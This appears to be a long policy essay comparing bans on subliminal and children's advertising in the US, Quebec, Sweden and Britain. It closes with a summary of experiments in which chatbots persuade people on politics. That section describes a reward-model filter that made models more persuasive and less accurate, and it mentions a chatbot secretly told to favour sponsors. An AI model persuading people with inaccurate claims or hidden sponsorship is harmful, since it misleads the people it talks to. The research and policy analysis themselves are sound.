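Some evidence supports the second view. The broadcasters' own ban was fifteen years old when "Get it" went on the air. Millions of people could have seen "RATS" during its two weeks on television, but it became a scandal only when a rival campaign publicized it, and other flashes may have gone unnoticed because no rival was looking for them. Stations also did not always regard the technique as forbidden. In 1978, four years after the FCC's notice, a television station in Wichita, Kansas, broadcast a hidden message urging a serial killer to contact the police chief, without success. Because the aim was to help the police, the case is weak evidence that advertisers felt free to ignore the policy.

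The public was eager to report violations. In 1962 a CBS announcer told a national audience that the credits of *To Tell the Truth* contained subliminal messages. Viewers and the FCC complained, although the network later explained that the announcement was a hoax. A company that regularly inserted subliminal flashes would have risked similar trouble if a disgruntled editor or competitor exposed it. The makers of the "Hüsker Dü?" commercial withdrew it without waiting for an order. Official penalties were so light that publicity seems to have deterred advertisers more.

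A third explanation is that there was very little to deter. American stations seem to have largely stopped their open experiments after 1958, when the industry added the ban to its code. But that was also the year the Canadian "Phone Now" broadcast failed and Vicary refused to release his data, so the timing fits both this explanation and deterrence by the ban.

Cinemas, shops and record companies did not need a broadcasting license, so their experience helps to show whether the bans or a lack of profit kept subliminal advertising off television. If it had been profitable and only the bans had stopped it, big brands would probably have moved it to cinemas, where Vicary claimed his success. There is little sign that they did so on any scale. The companies that made money from hidden messages mostly sold the messages themselves, for example on self-help tapes. Another product, a "Black Box"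 that cost $4,800 a year, played "I am honest. I will not steal" beneath the background music in shops. Buyers paid because they believed in these products, so sellers could make money whether or not the messages worked.

So the rules probably had some practical effect, but the small number of violations is little evidence of their strength, because companies readily obey a ban on something they don't want to do. Persuasion by chatbots would be a harder test, because a seller who could get anything like the effect in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment would have a strong reason to look for a way around the law.

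### Banning a technique that hardly works

The evidence that subliminal advertising works is weak, but the FCC's phrase "whether effective or not" suggests that the bans have a purpose that doesn't depend on it. A broadcaster who hides a message is trying to influence viewers in a way that prevents them from objecting. On this argument, trying to bypass viewers' judgment wrongs them even if they buy nothing, just as secretly reading a friend's diary wrongs the friend even if it contains nothing interesting.

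Other areas of law work this way. Legal writers have proposed treating subliminal messages as an invasion of privacy, which does not require the victim to have spent money. The FCC forbids stations, "as public trustees", to distort the news intentionally, and it looks for evidence that managers ordered the falsification rather than evidence that viewers were misled. A similar duty would explain why a station should not hide messages in its programs.

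Even some people who used the technique saw some merit in this objection. Schiller quotes a passage by Lloyd Silverman, a psychologist at New York University who studied subliminal messages as an aid to therapy, about the criticism that people in such experiments "are treated as inanimate objects". Silverman accepted that the criticism had some justification, though he was not sure how much. He believed his messages worked, but the criticism would apply equally if they did not.

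The obvious objection is that much legal advertising is also disrespectful. Schiller quotes a critic's list of slogans from the 1970s, including "Ultra-Brite gives your mouth sex appeal", an attempt to sell toothpaste by association. Viewers heard every word, but they may not have noticed the association forming. If an attempt to get around people's judgment justifies a ban, it is hard to see why this slogan should be legal. Otherwise, the case against subliminal messages has to depend on harm, and the evidence of harm is poor. Most people would also not want a government to make wide use of a power to prohibit harmless communication because it is insulting.

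Supporters of the bans can answer part of this. The toothpaste buyer knows that a company is trying to sell toothpaste and can laugh at the slogan, but the target of a hidden message cannot do either. Forbidding hidden messages also causes no legitimate loss, because a broadcaster can openly show anything it could flash for a thirtieth of a second. This seems a sufficient reason to keep a ban that does almost no harm, but it would not justify one that suppressed much useful speech, since an insult that changes nobody's behavior is a fairly small wrong by comparison.

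The argument from disrespect also applies more easily to some AI persuasion than to the rest. A company that secretly instructs a chatbot to favor a sponsor is hiding its purpose from the customer, which is disrespectful even if the customer ignores the recommendation. The company could avoid this by disclosing the sponsorship. But if a chatbot announces that it is trying to change someone's mind and uses relevant facts to do it, the argument gives no reason to ban it, however persuasive it is. Anyone who wants to ban that too would have to show that it causes harm.

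## The failed American attempt to ban television advertising to young children

In 1978 the FTC used the policy against subliminal messages as the model for a much larger proposal, a ban on all television advertising to children too young to understand what a commercial is for. Tracy Westen, who was in charge of developing the proposal, later explained the reasoning in *Government Regulation of Food Marketing to Children* (2006). Officials already regarded subliminal advertisements as deceptive. An ordinary commercial can get past a four-year-old's defenses in much the same way, so on this theory it deceives the child even if every word of it is true.

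### The petitions and the proposals

Action for Children's Television, a campaign group, first asked the FCC for a ban. In the early 1970s the FCC declined, and instead limited the advertising time in children's programs and restricted some confusing practices. EBSCO's *FTC Conducts Hearings on Ads Aimed at Children* gives the lack of clear research as a major reason. The group then petitioned the FTC, as did the Center for Science in the Public Interest and Consumers Union. According to the UCSF Industry Documents Library's *FTC Children's Advertising*, the petitions asked for a ban on advertising sugared snacks in programs directed at children or whose audiences were at least half children.

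The FTC's proposal went further and would have banned all television advertising to children under eight. For children aged eight to eleven, it would have banned television advertising for the sugary foods most likely to cause tooth decay. Companies could still have advertised other sugary products, such as soft drinks, to this older group if they also paid for health or nutrition messages. Westen explains that older children know a commercial is meant to sell something but cannot weigh the immediate pleasure of candy against cavities years later.

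Only the proposed rule for the youngest children was a categorical ban, like the one on subliminal advertising, because it would have applied whether or not the product was bad for them. Those for older children depended on evidence that particular foods were harmful.

The FTC can forbid practices that are "unfair" or "deceptive", and its staff argued that advertising to young children was both. Mnookin and Foote (1980), in *The "kid vid" crusade*, objected that the case relied mainly on unfairness, which had few precedents, instead of deception, which was better established and had narrower limits. The FTC had set out a broad definition of unfairness in 1964, when it tried to require health warnings on cigarettes. According to MacLeod, Brunins and Kertesz in *Three Rules and a Constitution*, the Supreme Court adopted that definition eight years later, apparently giving the agency almost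 unlimited authority. The choice of legal theory mattered because Congress later barred the FTC from using unfairness as the basis for rules on children's advertising.

### What children understand, and when

Both theories assumed that young children do not understand commercials, and the evidence for this was fairly good. Wilcox, Kunkel and colleagues reviewed it for the American Psychological Association in *Report of the APA Task Force on Advertising and Children* (2004). They found that most children under four or five do not consistently tell commercials from programs, and often describe a commercial as if it were a scene in the show. Slightly older children can tell the two apart, but in studies from the early 1970s they said the difference was that commercials were shorter or funnier.

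Broadcasters tried to help with announcements such as "We'll be right back after these messages." Experiments published between 1979 and 1981 found that these generally made no difference. Wilcox and colleagues think this is because the announcements looked too much like the programs and often featured the same characters.

Children come to understand later, at about seven or eight, that commercials are meant to persuade them. In a typical study from 1973, Ward and Wackman interviewed children aged five to twelve about the purpose of advertising, and separately sorted them into three levels of cognitive ability. The lowest level included 53% of the five- and six-year-olds and 41% of the seven- and eight-year-olds. Children at that level tended not to understand what commercials were for, which the researchers attributed to their being unable to take the advertiser's point of view. Children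 who watch a lot of television do no better than others of the same age, so practice doesn't seem to help much.

Interviews may underestimate children who understand more than they can put into words. In a 1980 study designed to avoid this problem, children aged three to six watched a commercial and pointed to a picture of what it was meant to get them to do. About 80% chose a mother and child buying cereal over a child watching television. But with only two pictures, half of the children would have been right by guessing, and several later attempts to reproduce the result failed.

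The age of seven or eight is also only an average. Wilcox and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which fewer than half of eight-year-olds understood that advertisements are meant to persuade. A meta-analysis of 23 studies found a correlation of 0.37 between age and understanding, so age accounted for only about 14% of the variation. Wilcox and colleagues criticize that analysis for combining two kinds of understanding. A child may know that a commercial is meant to sell a toy without realizing that it therefore exaggerates how good the toy is.

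The evidence is much weaker on whether this knowledge helps a child resist advertising. Wilcox and colleagues found far less research on when children begin to discount what advertisers tell them. In one experiment they describe, researchers showed children aged five to eight at a two-week camp commercials for either fruit and fruit juice or candy and a sugary drink, and the commercials affected what the children chose to eat and drink. The older campers may have understood the commercials better, but Wilcox and colleagues do not report whether they were less affected.

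Evidence about teenagers suggests that understanding an advertisement's purpose is not enough to protect them from its influence. Wilcox and colleagues conclude that advertising contributes to underage smoking and drinking, and most teenagers presumably know what a beer commercial is for. This doesn't prove that the knowledge is useless, since teenagers might drink even more without it. To find out, researchers would have to compare children who were alike in other ways but differed in whether they knew they were seeing an advertisement. If that knowledge gave little protection, there would be less reason to draw the line at eight. Supporters of a ban could then argue for protecting older children too, while opponents could reply that the same argument would cover adults.

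### The hearings and the campaign against the FTC

The FTC held hearings in San Francisco and Washington in early 1979. The transcripts ran to more than 6,000 pages and the written comments to more than 60,000.

The industries that opposed the proposal raised $16 million, about a quarter of the FTC's budget. According to Westen, the opponents included makers of cereal, candy and toys, as well as broadcasters and wheat farmers. Even cigarette companies joined because they expected to be next. Westen came to think that combining so many proposals in one proceeding had been a mistake, because it united opponents who might otherwise have stayed out.

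The most damaging attack came from The Washington Post, which usually supported the FTC. In March 1978 it called the proposal "a preposterous intervention" that would make the agency "a great national nanny". Pertschuk (1981), the FTC's chairman, admitted in *Stoning the National Nanny* that he had expected politicians to avoid siding with "junk food" advertisers against the American family. The editorial let politicians argue that the FTC itself threatened the family by taking over decisions that belonged to parents.

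The opponents also went to court. A district judge disqualified Pertschuk for bias because of a speech he had given about children's advertising. An appeals court reversed the decision, but he withdrew from the case anyway.

In 1980 Congress let the FTC's funding lapse, which briefly shut the agency down. Congress then passed the Federal Trade Commission Improvements Act, which barred the FTC from using unfairness as the basis for any rule in this proceeding or a substantially similar one. The FTC could in principle still have based a rule on deception. But Ronald Reagan won the presidency that November and appointed a new chairman who opposed the proposal, and by March 1981 it no longer had enough votes.

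Writers still disagree about why Congress acted so harshly. Beales (2004) says in *Advertising to Kids and the FTC* that Congress was reacting to a "grossly overreaching proposal". Beales had studied local television advertising for the proceeding and later ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau. This is the usual account, and Beales is often cited for it, but Luke Herrine called it a myth in an interview with The Capitol Forum. Pertschuk's lecture partly supports Herrine, because it describes funeral directors, used-car dealers and many other businesses lobbying the same Congress over FTC actions unrelated to children. The children's proposal was probably the easiest FTC action to ridicule, but it was not the only reason Congress acted.

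### The 1981 conclusion and the problem of the audience

The staff's final report, in March 1981, found that children aged six and under could not understand or evaluate the persuasive message in advertising, and that television advertising to children was "a legitimate cause for public concern". However, it found no "workable solutions" that the FTC could put into effect by rule "at the present time". The commission accepted the staff's recommendation and closed the proceeding that autumn. Westen writes that it ended "primarily for political reasons", but agrees that the practical difficulties were real.

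The staff rejected disclosure because young children would not understand a warning either. Plainer wording can help children understand simple facts. Wilcox and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of children from kindergarten to second grade understood "some assembly required", while more than twice as many understood "you have to put it together". But an advertiser's motives are harder to grasp than the fact that a toy needs assembly.

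That left a ban, and the staff had to decide which commercials it would cover. They first considered the share of the audience aged two to six. If the ban applied only to programs where these children made up at least half of the audience, or even 30%, it would affect only one network program, *Captain Kangaroo*. A threshold of 20% would cover 24 network programs, most of them on weekend mornings.

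Suppose one of those programs had a million viewers and only just reached the 20% threshold. A ban would protect 200,000 young children, but it would also remove the advertising for 800,000 older viewers, many of whom understood it. Even the young children would get limited protection, because only 13% of their viewing took place on weekend mornings. If a child saw 20,000 commercials a year, spread evenly over their viewing hours, removing every weekend-morning commercial would still leave 17,400.

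Other definitions worked no better. According to Westen, young children's favorite program was *I Love Lucy*, so a ban on advertising in the programs they liked most would have started there. The staff also considered banning commercials "aimed at" young children, but could not decide whether that referred to the advertiser's intention or the commercial's effect. These commercials usually appealed to older children too.

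A ban covering all children under twelve, like Quebec's for those under thirteen, would have been easier to apply than one covering only the youngest. Abel (1979), who analyzed network advertising for the proceeding, counted commercials for sugary foods, toys and restaurants in three months of 1977. There were 3,041 in programs where children aged two to eleven made up at least half of the audience. Lowering the threshold to 20% raised the total only to 3,761, so most of these commercials were in programs watched mainly by children under twelve. But the evidence that young children don't understand advertising would not have justified the broader ban, because most ten-year-olds do understand it.

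Even the broader ban would have missed most of the advertisements children saw. *Children's Exposure to TV Advertising in 1977 and 2004* (Holt, Ippolito and colleagues, 2007) estimates that in 1977 children under twelve saw only about a quarter of their television advertisements in programs with mostly child audiences. By 2004, after the growth of cable channels for children, the share was about a third, and about half for food advertisements. This increase casts some doubt on Beales's view that the audience had not changed significantly since the 1970s.

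The networks also pointed out that advertising paid for children's programs. A ban based on audience share would have taken the most money from the programs that were best at attracting young children. Westen thought the FCC could have required broadcasters to show such programs without advertising, but the FTC had no power to promise that.

The overlap between child and adult audiences could also create a free-speech problem under the First Amendment. In 2001 the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts ban on outdoor tobacco advertising within 1,000 feet of schools and playgrounds, partly because it kept lawful information from adults. Westen answers that the First Amendment doesn't protect deceptive speech, but a cereal commercial that deceives a five-year-old may not deceive a parent who is also watching.

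A chatbot normally talks to one person at a time, so a rule against advertising to young children need not deprive any adult of information. But the company would have to know the user's age, and that problem is not necessarily easier to solve.

### What replaced the ban

The FCC's limits on advertising time did not last through the 1980s. Education Week (1982) reported that FCC chairman Mark Fowler suggested at a hearing that parents turn off the television more often. By 1989 Congress was considering a bill to restore the limits, and in 1990 it passed the Children's Television Act. CatholicPhilly's *A long history of advertising to kids* (2017) gives the limits as 12 minutes an hour on weekdays and 10.5 on weekends. These are much easier to enforce than a ban based on what children understand, since anyone with a recording and a clock can check them, but they still allow commercials to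 fill up to a fifth of each weekday hour.

The FCC also restricts "host-selling", in which a character from a program appears in a commercial shown with it. For example, Fred Flintstone cannot sell Fruity Pebbles during a break in *The Flintstones*. Host-selling makes commercials especially hard for young children to recognize, but even without it, they may not understand an ordinary commercial.

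The FTC went back to challenging individual advertisements, which it judges from the point of view of an ordinary child in the intended audience. The toys in its cases included a ballerina doll that could not dance unaided and a toy horse called Nugget that could not stand on its own.

There is one small exception to this case-by-case approach. In the early 1990s, characters such as Santa Claus and Popeye appeared in commercials urging children to call 900 numbers, which typically charged their parents' phone bills $2 for the first minute and 45 cents for each minute after that. Congress passed a law on the subject in 1992, and the FTC then categorically banned advertising these services to children under twelve, except for genuine educational services. Beales thinks rules like this succeeded because they dealt with things parents could not control. It must also have helped that the ban covered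 a single service with an obvious cost, and that Congress had asked for it.

Much of the rest depends on self-regulation. The advertising industry's Children's Advertising Review Unit has voluntary guidelines for advertising to children under twelve. Beales calls its enforcement active and says it handled more than 100 cases and inquiries a year. In the same year, Wilcox and colleagues called the industry's code "exceedingly vague" and said nobody actively enforced it. The number of cases suggests this criticism was too harsh, but it doesn't show how many advertisers broke the guidelines without being noticed. The FTC later recommended changes to deter companies from repeatedly violating the guidelines.

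Self-regulation seems to work better when the government checks compliance. In 1999 the FTC found that only half of alcohol companies followed their own rule against advertising to audiences that were at least half under 21. It published that result and checked again in 2003, when compliance was 99%. But the rule was also easy to follow, because many of the programs most popular with young people have mostly adult audiences.

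Advertising has since moved to places the television rules do not cover. Writing soon after Google introduced its YouTube Kids app, Angela Campbell found that it contained many videos that would have broken the FCC's rules on broadcast or cable television. They included brand channels and "unboxing" videos, in which someone opens a new toy on camera. Google had designed the app for children aged five and under, so it had the separate audience of very young children that the FTC's staff could not find in 1981.

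## Quebec's ban on advertising to children under 13

In 1980, while Congress was forcing the FTC to retreat, Quebec's ban took effect. It was broader than the one the FTC had proposed, covering commercial advertising to children under thirteen in every medium. Officials and judges in Quebec weigh three factors to decide which advertisements count as children's advertisements, a question the FTC's staff had been unable to resolve, instead of applying a fixed audience threshold.

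### What the law forbids

Section 248 of the Consumer Protection Act bans advertising to children under 13 regardless of the product's merits, with a few exceptions set by regulation. The Office de la protection du consommateur's *Mémoire présenté à la Commission spéciale sur les impacts des écrans* (2025), a brief to a committee of the provincial legislature, explains that an advertisement meant for children is as illegal for spring water as for a sugary drink.

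Section 252 defines advertising to include preparing, publishing, distributing and broadcasting a message, so a toy company, its advertising agency and the television station can all break the law. This avoids the gap that the "RATS" case exposed in the American policy on subliminal messages. The law also covers influencers who promote a product in return for money or free samples. Because the act names no particular medium, the agency that enforces it applies it to new media as they appear. A company that paid for a chatbot to recommend its cereal to a ten-year-old in Quebec would presumably already be breaking the law.

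The agency quotes a legal textbook on why the legislature acted. One familiar reason is that children are credulous and cannot judge the goods on offer. Another is that children have no income, so companies should address the adults who will have to pay. This second reason doesn't depend on what children understand, since a twelve-year-old may know that a toy commercial exaggerates and still need a parent to buy the toy. It therefore supports an age limit of thirteen better than the research on comprehension does, although it is a less serious complaint because parents can refuse.

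Section 249 lists the three factors: the nature and intended purpose of the product, how the advertisement presents it, and when and where the advertisement appears. The list is not exhaustive, and no single factor is decisive. Under the same section, an advertiser cannot escape the ban merely by showing that the program or magazine was meant for adults, or for both adults and children.

The agency's guide for businesses, *Publicité destinée aux enfants de moins de 13 ans* (2012), explains how the factors combine:

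| Product | Where the advertisement reaches children | Where it reaches mainly other people |
|---|---|---|
| Made for children, such as toys and some candy | Forbidden | Forbidden if the design appeals to children |
| Made for everyone but very attractive to children, such as fast food and amusement parks | Forbidden if the design appeals to children | Allowed if the design does not appeal to children |
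| Of no special interest to children, such as cleaning products | Allowed if the design does not appeal to children | Allowed |

So a fast-food chain can advertise during a family program, provided the commercial has no cartoon animals or catchy children's song. Labelling an advertisement as meant for adults doesn't make it legal. In one of the guide's invented examples, a dairy gives children at a day camp a coloring book that contains coupons for strawberry milk. The advertisement is illegal even though the book is marked "for parents".

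The ban has three exceptions. Companies may advertise to children in children's magazines that are for sale and come out at least every three months. They may also announce shows for children, and they may use shop windows, displays, packaging and labels designed to appeal to children. A company can put elves and princesses on a cereal box, but it cannot use the box to tell a child to ask Mom to buy the cereal. Educational messages are also legal, because they are not commercial. A campaign for bicycle helmets may name its sponsor in plain type, but it may not show the logo of a sponsor whose products interest children, or recommend a brand of helmet.

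Enforcing the ban requires no proof of harm, but someone must judge whether each advertisement was directed at children, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree. This makes the ban harder to apply than the bans on subliminal flashes.

### Irwin Toy and disputed science

After the agency warned Irwin Toy about its television commercials, the company asked the courts in 1980 to declare the ban invalid. The first court refused, but the Court of Appeal ruled for the company on free expression grounds. Quebec's attorney general appealed, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban by three votes to two in *Irwin Toy Ltd. v. Québec (Procureur général)* (1989).

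The case concerned whether the ban violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the part of the constitution that protects free expression. Quebec had used a clause that lets a legislature exempt a law from parts of the Charter for five years at a time. That exemption lapsed in June 1987 and the legislature did not renew it, so when the Supreme Court heard the case that November, Quebec had to justify the ban under the Charter.

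The judges first had to decide whether advertising to children counted as expression. They defined expression broadly, as any activity that attempts to convey a meaning, and saw no good reason to exclude commercial messages. They then looked at the purpose of the law. A law that controls only the physical consequences of an activity does not have the purpose of restricting expression, even if the activity is expressive. But Quebec's law was meant to prevent harm that came from the message's influence on the child, so it infringed free expression.

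That did not make the ban invalid, because the Charter allows "reasonable limits" that a government can justify. Quebec had to show that its aim was important enough, that the ban served the aim, that it restricted expression as little as reasonably possible, and that its effects were proportionate. Irwin Toy also argued that the three factors were too vague to count as a legal limit, but the judges thought the factors gave courts enough guidance.

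Quebec relied heavily on the 1981 FTC staff report as evidence. The Canadian court's majority accepted the report's finding about children aged six and under, and concluded that television advertising aimed at young children was "per se manipulative". The court also allowed Quebec to use research published after it passed the ban, as long as the research supported the law's original purpose.

The ban was harder to justify for children aged seven to twelve because Quebec's studies disagreed about when children can evaluate advertising as adults do, placing the change somewhere between seven and adolescence. The majority asked whether the legislature had a reasonable basis for drawing the line at 13, without trying to settle the question itself, and said that courts should not second-guess a reasonable choice between conflicting studies. Less restrictive measures existed, but the court refused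 to make legislatures "choose the least ambitious means to protect vulnerable groups". Advertisers could also still address parents, so the majority thought they would mainly lose some revenue.

The majority reasoned that judges are well placed to decide whether the state has gone too far when it prosecutes one accused person. A law on children's advertising, by contrast, weighs one group's interests against another's, often on uncertain evidence, and the majority thought elected politicians should have more room to make that choice.

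Justice McIntyre, joined by Justice Beetz, dissented. He agreed that the ban infringed free expression but thought Quebec had failed to show that advertising put children at risk. Even if it had, he saw no attempt at proportion in a total ban below an arbitrary age. He also rejected the argument that the restriction was too minor to matter, since a government could defend many small restrictions in the same way.

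McIntyre had a good point about the older children. The strongest evidence before the court concerned children under seven, but the majority accepted it as support for a ban that also covers twelve-year-olds. His own standard would have been very hard to meet, though, because researchers can rarely isolate the harm that advertising does to a child from everything else in the child's life. The ruling gives some support to legislatures that want to ban AI persuasion before the science is settled. That support is weaker for bans meant to protect adults. The court deferred to the legislature partly because children are a vulnerable group, so a government would first have to show that adults talking to a chatbot are comparably vulnerable.

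### Fast-food purchases and obesity

The best-known evaluation of the ban is *Fast-Food Consumption and the Ban on Advertising Targeting Children*, by Tirtha Dhar and Kathy Baylis (2011). They used Canadian surveys of household food spending from 1984 to 1992. Because the ban was already in effect by then, they could not simply compare spending before and after it, so they compared households that the ban should have affected with similar households that it should not have.

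Language differences made it possible to measure the ban's effect. French-speaking children in Quebec mostly watched television made in the province, where the ban applied, while English-speaking children could also watch stations from Ontario and the United States, which still carried children's commercials. Households without children should have been largely unaffected, whatever language they spoke.

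Dhar and Baylis combined these comparisons in a triple difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that having children raises a French-speaking Quebec household's chance of buying fast food in a given week by 5 percentage points, and an English-speaking Quebec household's chance by 12. Some of that 7-point gap might reflect a general difference between French- and English-speaking families, so the researchers subtract the same gap in Ontario, where there was no ban. If the Ontario gap is 1 point, they can attribute the remaining 6 points to the ban.

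They estimated that the ban reduced the likelihood that an affected household bought fast food in a given week by 13%. Households that did buy it spent about as much as before, so the effect came from fewer purchases. In total, they put the reduction in fast-food spending at US$88 million a year. They concluded that such bans can work provided that media markets do not overlap.

This design rules out some alternative explanations. A general French-Canadian preference for home cooking, for example, should also appear in households without children and in French-speaking households in Ontario. But the estimate would still be wrong if something other than the ban made French-speaking Quebec parents in particular avoid fast food, such as different working hours or fewer suitable restaurants nearby. French-speaking families in Ontario are also an imperfect comparison, because they live among a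 much larger English-speaking population. The researchers had no data from before 1980, so they could not check whether the difference already existed.

An earlier study of the ban used the American advertising that still reached Quebec. In *A Quasi-Experiment Assessing the Effectiveness of TV Advertising Directed to Children*, Marvin Goldberg (1990) found that English-speaking children in Montreal recognized more toys and had more children's cereals at home than French-speaking children, who watched less American commercial television. In both language groups, children who watched more American commercial television had more of those cereals. This is consistent with an effect of advertising, but families who allow a lot of television may also be more willing to buy sugary cereal.

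Campaigners sometimes claim more than this research can support. The Ontario Public Health Association's *Marketing to Children Ban* (2013), a set of slides on the lessons from Quebec, states as fact that the benefits last into adulthood, citing Dhar and Baylis, who had offered that finding only tentatively.

Lower fast-food purchases don't necessarily mean less obesity either, since a family that skips a burger may eat something just as fattening at home. Statistics Canada measured children's height and weight in 2004 and found that 23% of those aged two to seventeen in Quebec were overweight or obese, compared with 26% nationally and 22% in Alberta, which had no such ban. These figures make it hard to credit the ban with Quebec's below-average rate, but they don't show that it had no effect on weight, because provinces also differ in income, diet and much else.

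Quebec's children still see plenty of food advertising. Monique Potvin Kent and colleagues (2011) asked 428 children aged ten to twelve in Quebec and Ontario to keep diaries of what they watched, then analyzed the commercials in their favorite programs. The ban did not appear to limit the amount of food advertising these children saw, although the types of food and the selling techniques differed in the programs that French-speaking children preferred. The law does not stop companies from advertising food to adults, and children of that age watch many of the programs that adults watch.

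### Complaints, fines and foreign companies

Most cases begin with a complaint to the agency from a consumer or an organization such as a health or consumer group. The agency can also investigate on its own initiative. It usually has milder options than prosecution, such as sending a reminder of the law or a formal notice that appears beside the company's name on a public website for three years. Its president can also accept a binding promise to comply, impose an administrative penalty or ask a court for an injunction.

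Prosecutions have tended to end in small fines. In 2009 the food company Saputo pleaded guilty to 22 charges over a campaign that used a gorilla called Igor to promote muffins in daycare centers. It paid C$44,000, or C$2,000 a charge, a trivial sum for a company with billions in annual sales. The bad publicity may have hurt it more. The agency also pursued the makers of Lucky Charms cereal over online marketing. Larose explained that this case confirmed that the law, drafted with television and print in mind, applied to websites.

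The maximum penalties rose on January 5, 2025. According to the Office de la protection du consommateur, a court can now fine an individual up to $87,500 and a company up to $175,000. In some situations, the fine can reach 5% of worldwide sales. For a large technology company, that could be billions of dollars, which is a much better deterrent than the fine Saputo paid.

Parents can sue as well. In 2018 a Quebec judge allowed a class action against McDonald's over the way it promoted Happy Meal toys in its restaurants. The father who brought it said that his children's demands for the toys had led him to buy the meals. Lawsuits like this are useful where an agency has few investigators, although it can be hard to calculate damages for the pressure children put on their parents.

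Enforcement is harder when the advertiser is abroad. Quebec could not stop American stations from broadcasting commercials across the border in the 1980s, and the agency's 2025 brief lists foreign companies and collecting evidence as two problems with digital advertising. According to the brief, companies can now also choose their audience by browsing habits or vulnerability. Parents can record a television commercial and send it to the agency, but they may have no record of an online advertisement that appears once on their child's tablet.

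### Sweden and broadcasts from abroad

Some advertising got past Sweden's ban, for a legal reason as well as a technical one. The 1996 version, translated in *Ban on Advertising to Children*, forbade television advertising whose objective was to capture the attention of children under twelve. It also kept most advertising out of the breaks immediately before and after children's programs, which officials could enforce without judging an advertiser's objective. Unlike Quebec's law, it covered only television.

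The test case concerned a magazine about dinosaurs. *Court of Justice of the EC* (Kabel, 1997) explains that an Italian group printed it in Italy and its subsidiary De Agostini distributed it in Sweden. The commercial ran on TV3, a channel based in England that broadcast by satellite to Denmark, Sweden and Norway. Each country received the same pictures with a soundtrack in its own language. Sweden's consumer ombudsman, who enforced the country's marketing laws, took De Agostini to court.

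On July 9, 1997, the European Court of Justice ruled that Sweden could not apply its ban on advertising to children to a broadcaster established in another member state. European law already had a complete set of rules on television advertising to children, and British regulators were responsible for applying them to TV3, the broadcaster in the case. Enforcing the Swedish ban as well would have put the channel under what the European Audiovisual Observatory calls "double control". Sweden could still apply its rules on misleading advertising to foreign broadcasts, as long as it did not unduly restrict trade in services, because European law had only partly harmonized those rules.

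Sweden could also keep the stricter ban for its own broadcasters. It was then the only EU country with a general ban on advertising to children under twelve, according to European Voice (1997). Swedish channels therefore had to refuse commercials that competitors could broadcast to the same viewers from England, which penalized the broadcasters that were easiest to supervise. A country that banned AI persuasion by itself could have the same problem with chatbots run from abroad, especially if a trade agreement or shared rules limited its response. Sweden could still apply its general standard against misleading advertising to commercials from abroad, but not its ban on advertising to children.

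### Britain's restrictions on less healthy food

Britain restricts advertising by product rather than by audience. Since January 5, 2026, television channels may not show advertisements for "less healthy" food and drink between 5:30 a.m. and 9 p.m., and companies may not pay to advertise these products online at any hour. The rules cover a product if it belongs to one of thirteen categories, such as soft drinks, breakfast cereals and pizza, and fails a nutritional test that weighs its sugar, salt, saturated fat and calories against ingredients such as fiber and protein.

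A regulator can apply the policy by calculating a cereal's score and checking the time of the broadcast, which is much easier than weighing Quebec's three factors to decide whether an advertisement is directed at children. Its online ban has the disadvantage of also covering advertisements that only adults will see. Toy companies can still advertise to five-year-olds because the policy is based on the harm that certain foods do, whereas Quebec's law would forbid even a children's advertisement for carrots.

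The British rules have large gaps. They exempt businesses with fewer than 250 employees, and the online ban covers only paid advertising, so a company can still promote its chocolate on its own social media accounts. A company may also advertise its brand if viewers could not reasonably identify a particular less healthy product. The government delayed the start of the restrictions to clarify this exemption after the food industry objected that the law might cover brand advertising. A burger chain can therefore advertise on television at teatime by showing only its logo. In Quebec a logo or mascot counts as an advertisement in its own right, and the same commercial could be illegal if it appealed to children.

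The British government expects the restrictions to remove up to 7.2 billion calories a year from children's diets and prevent about 20,000 cases of childhood obesity. The calorie reduction would average less than two calories a day for each of roughly 12 million children. The effect could be larger for children who see the most advertising, and a small benefit may be worth having if the policy costs little. But these figures are forecasts, and the restrictions have been in force for less than a year, which is too short to tell whether fewer children become obese.

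## Political persuasion experiments with language models

Researchers had to infer the effect of Quebec's ban from household surveys taken years after it began. Chatbots are easier to study because an experimenter can randomly assign people to talk to one and ask for their opinions right afterwards. Most of the large experiments have been about politics. Chatbots changed people's minds in these experiments, and the best ones are now more persuasive than skilled humans in written conversation.

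### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The largest experiment so far, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025, tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. The researchers counted 76,977 participants, whereas Simon gives more than 42,000. The larger number is the sum of three studies, with 29,560, 27,605 and 19,812 participants. All three recruited British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and someone who joined two of the studies would count twice. The smaller figure is therefore probably the number of different people.

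Participants gave their opinion on an issue before and after discussing it with a chatbot instructed to argue for one side. They had to complete only two exchanges but averaged seven, over about nine minutes. Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people's opinions by 6.1 points on a 100-point scale, and talking with the model moved them by almost three points more.

Larger models were somewhat more persuasive, and each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them added about 1.6 points. Post-training could matter more. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.62 points, and the March 2025 version moved them by 11.76. The two versions were probably the same size and differed only in post-training.

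The researchers also tried post-training for persuasion. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations had almost no effect. Using a reward model to choose among the chatbot's draft replies, without changing the chatbot itself, worked better. If the reward model predicted that one draft would leave the person at 54 on the scale and another would leave them at 57, the system sent the second.

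The filter increased the effect of openly released models by 2.32 points, from 7.3 points. The effect of the smallest, a version of Meta's Llama that can run on a laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9, which is presumably the 51% gain that the researchers report as their maximum. With the filter, it was at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for choosing among them to matter much.

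Building a first-rate persuader this way still takes more than a laptop. The reward model that chose the small model's replies was a version of the much larger GPT-4o, and the researchers had trained it on more than 56,000 conversations in which they knew how far people's opinions had moved. Few campaigns have data like that, but a company with a popular chatbot could collect it fairly easily.

### More claims and more errors

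The most effective instruction, which produced the 27% gain, was to concentrate on facts and evidence. Two techniques well regarded by political scientists, moral reframing (fitting an argument to the listener's moral values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before arguing), did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

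Many of the claims were wrong. The researchers used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from 0 to 100, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50. But when the March 2025 GPT-4o was told to use information, only 62% of its claims did, compared with 78% under other instructions. Selecting replies with the reward model also made the open models slightly less accurate. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than the older one but about 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

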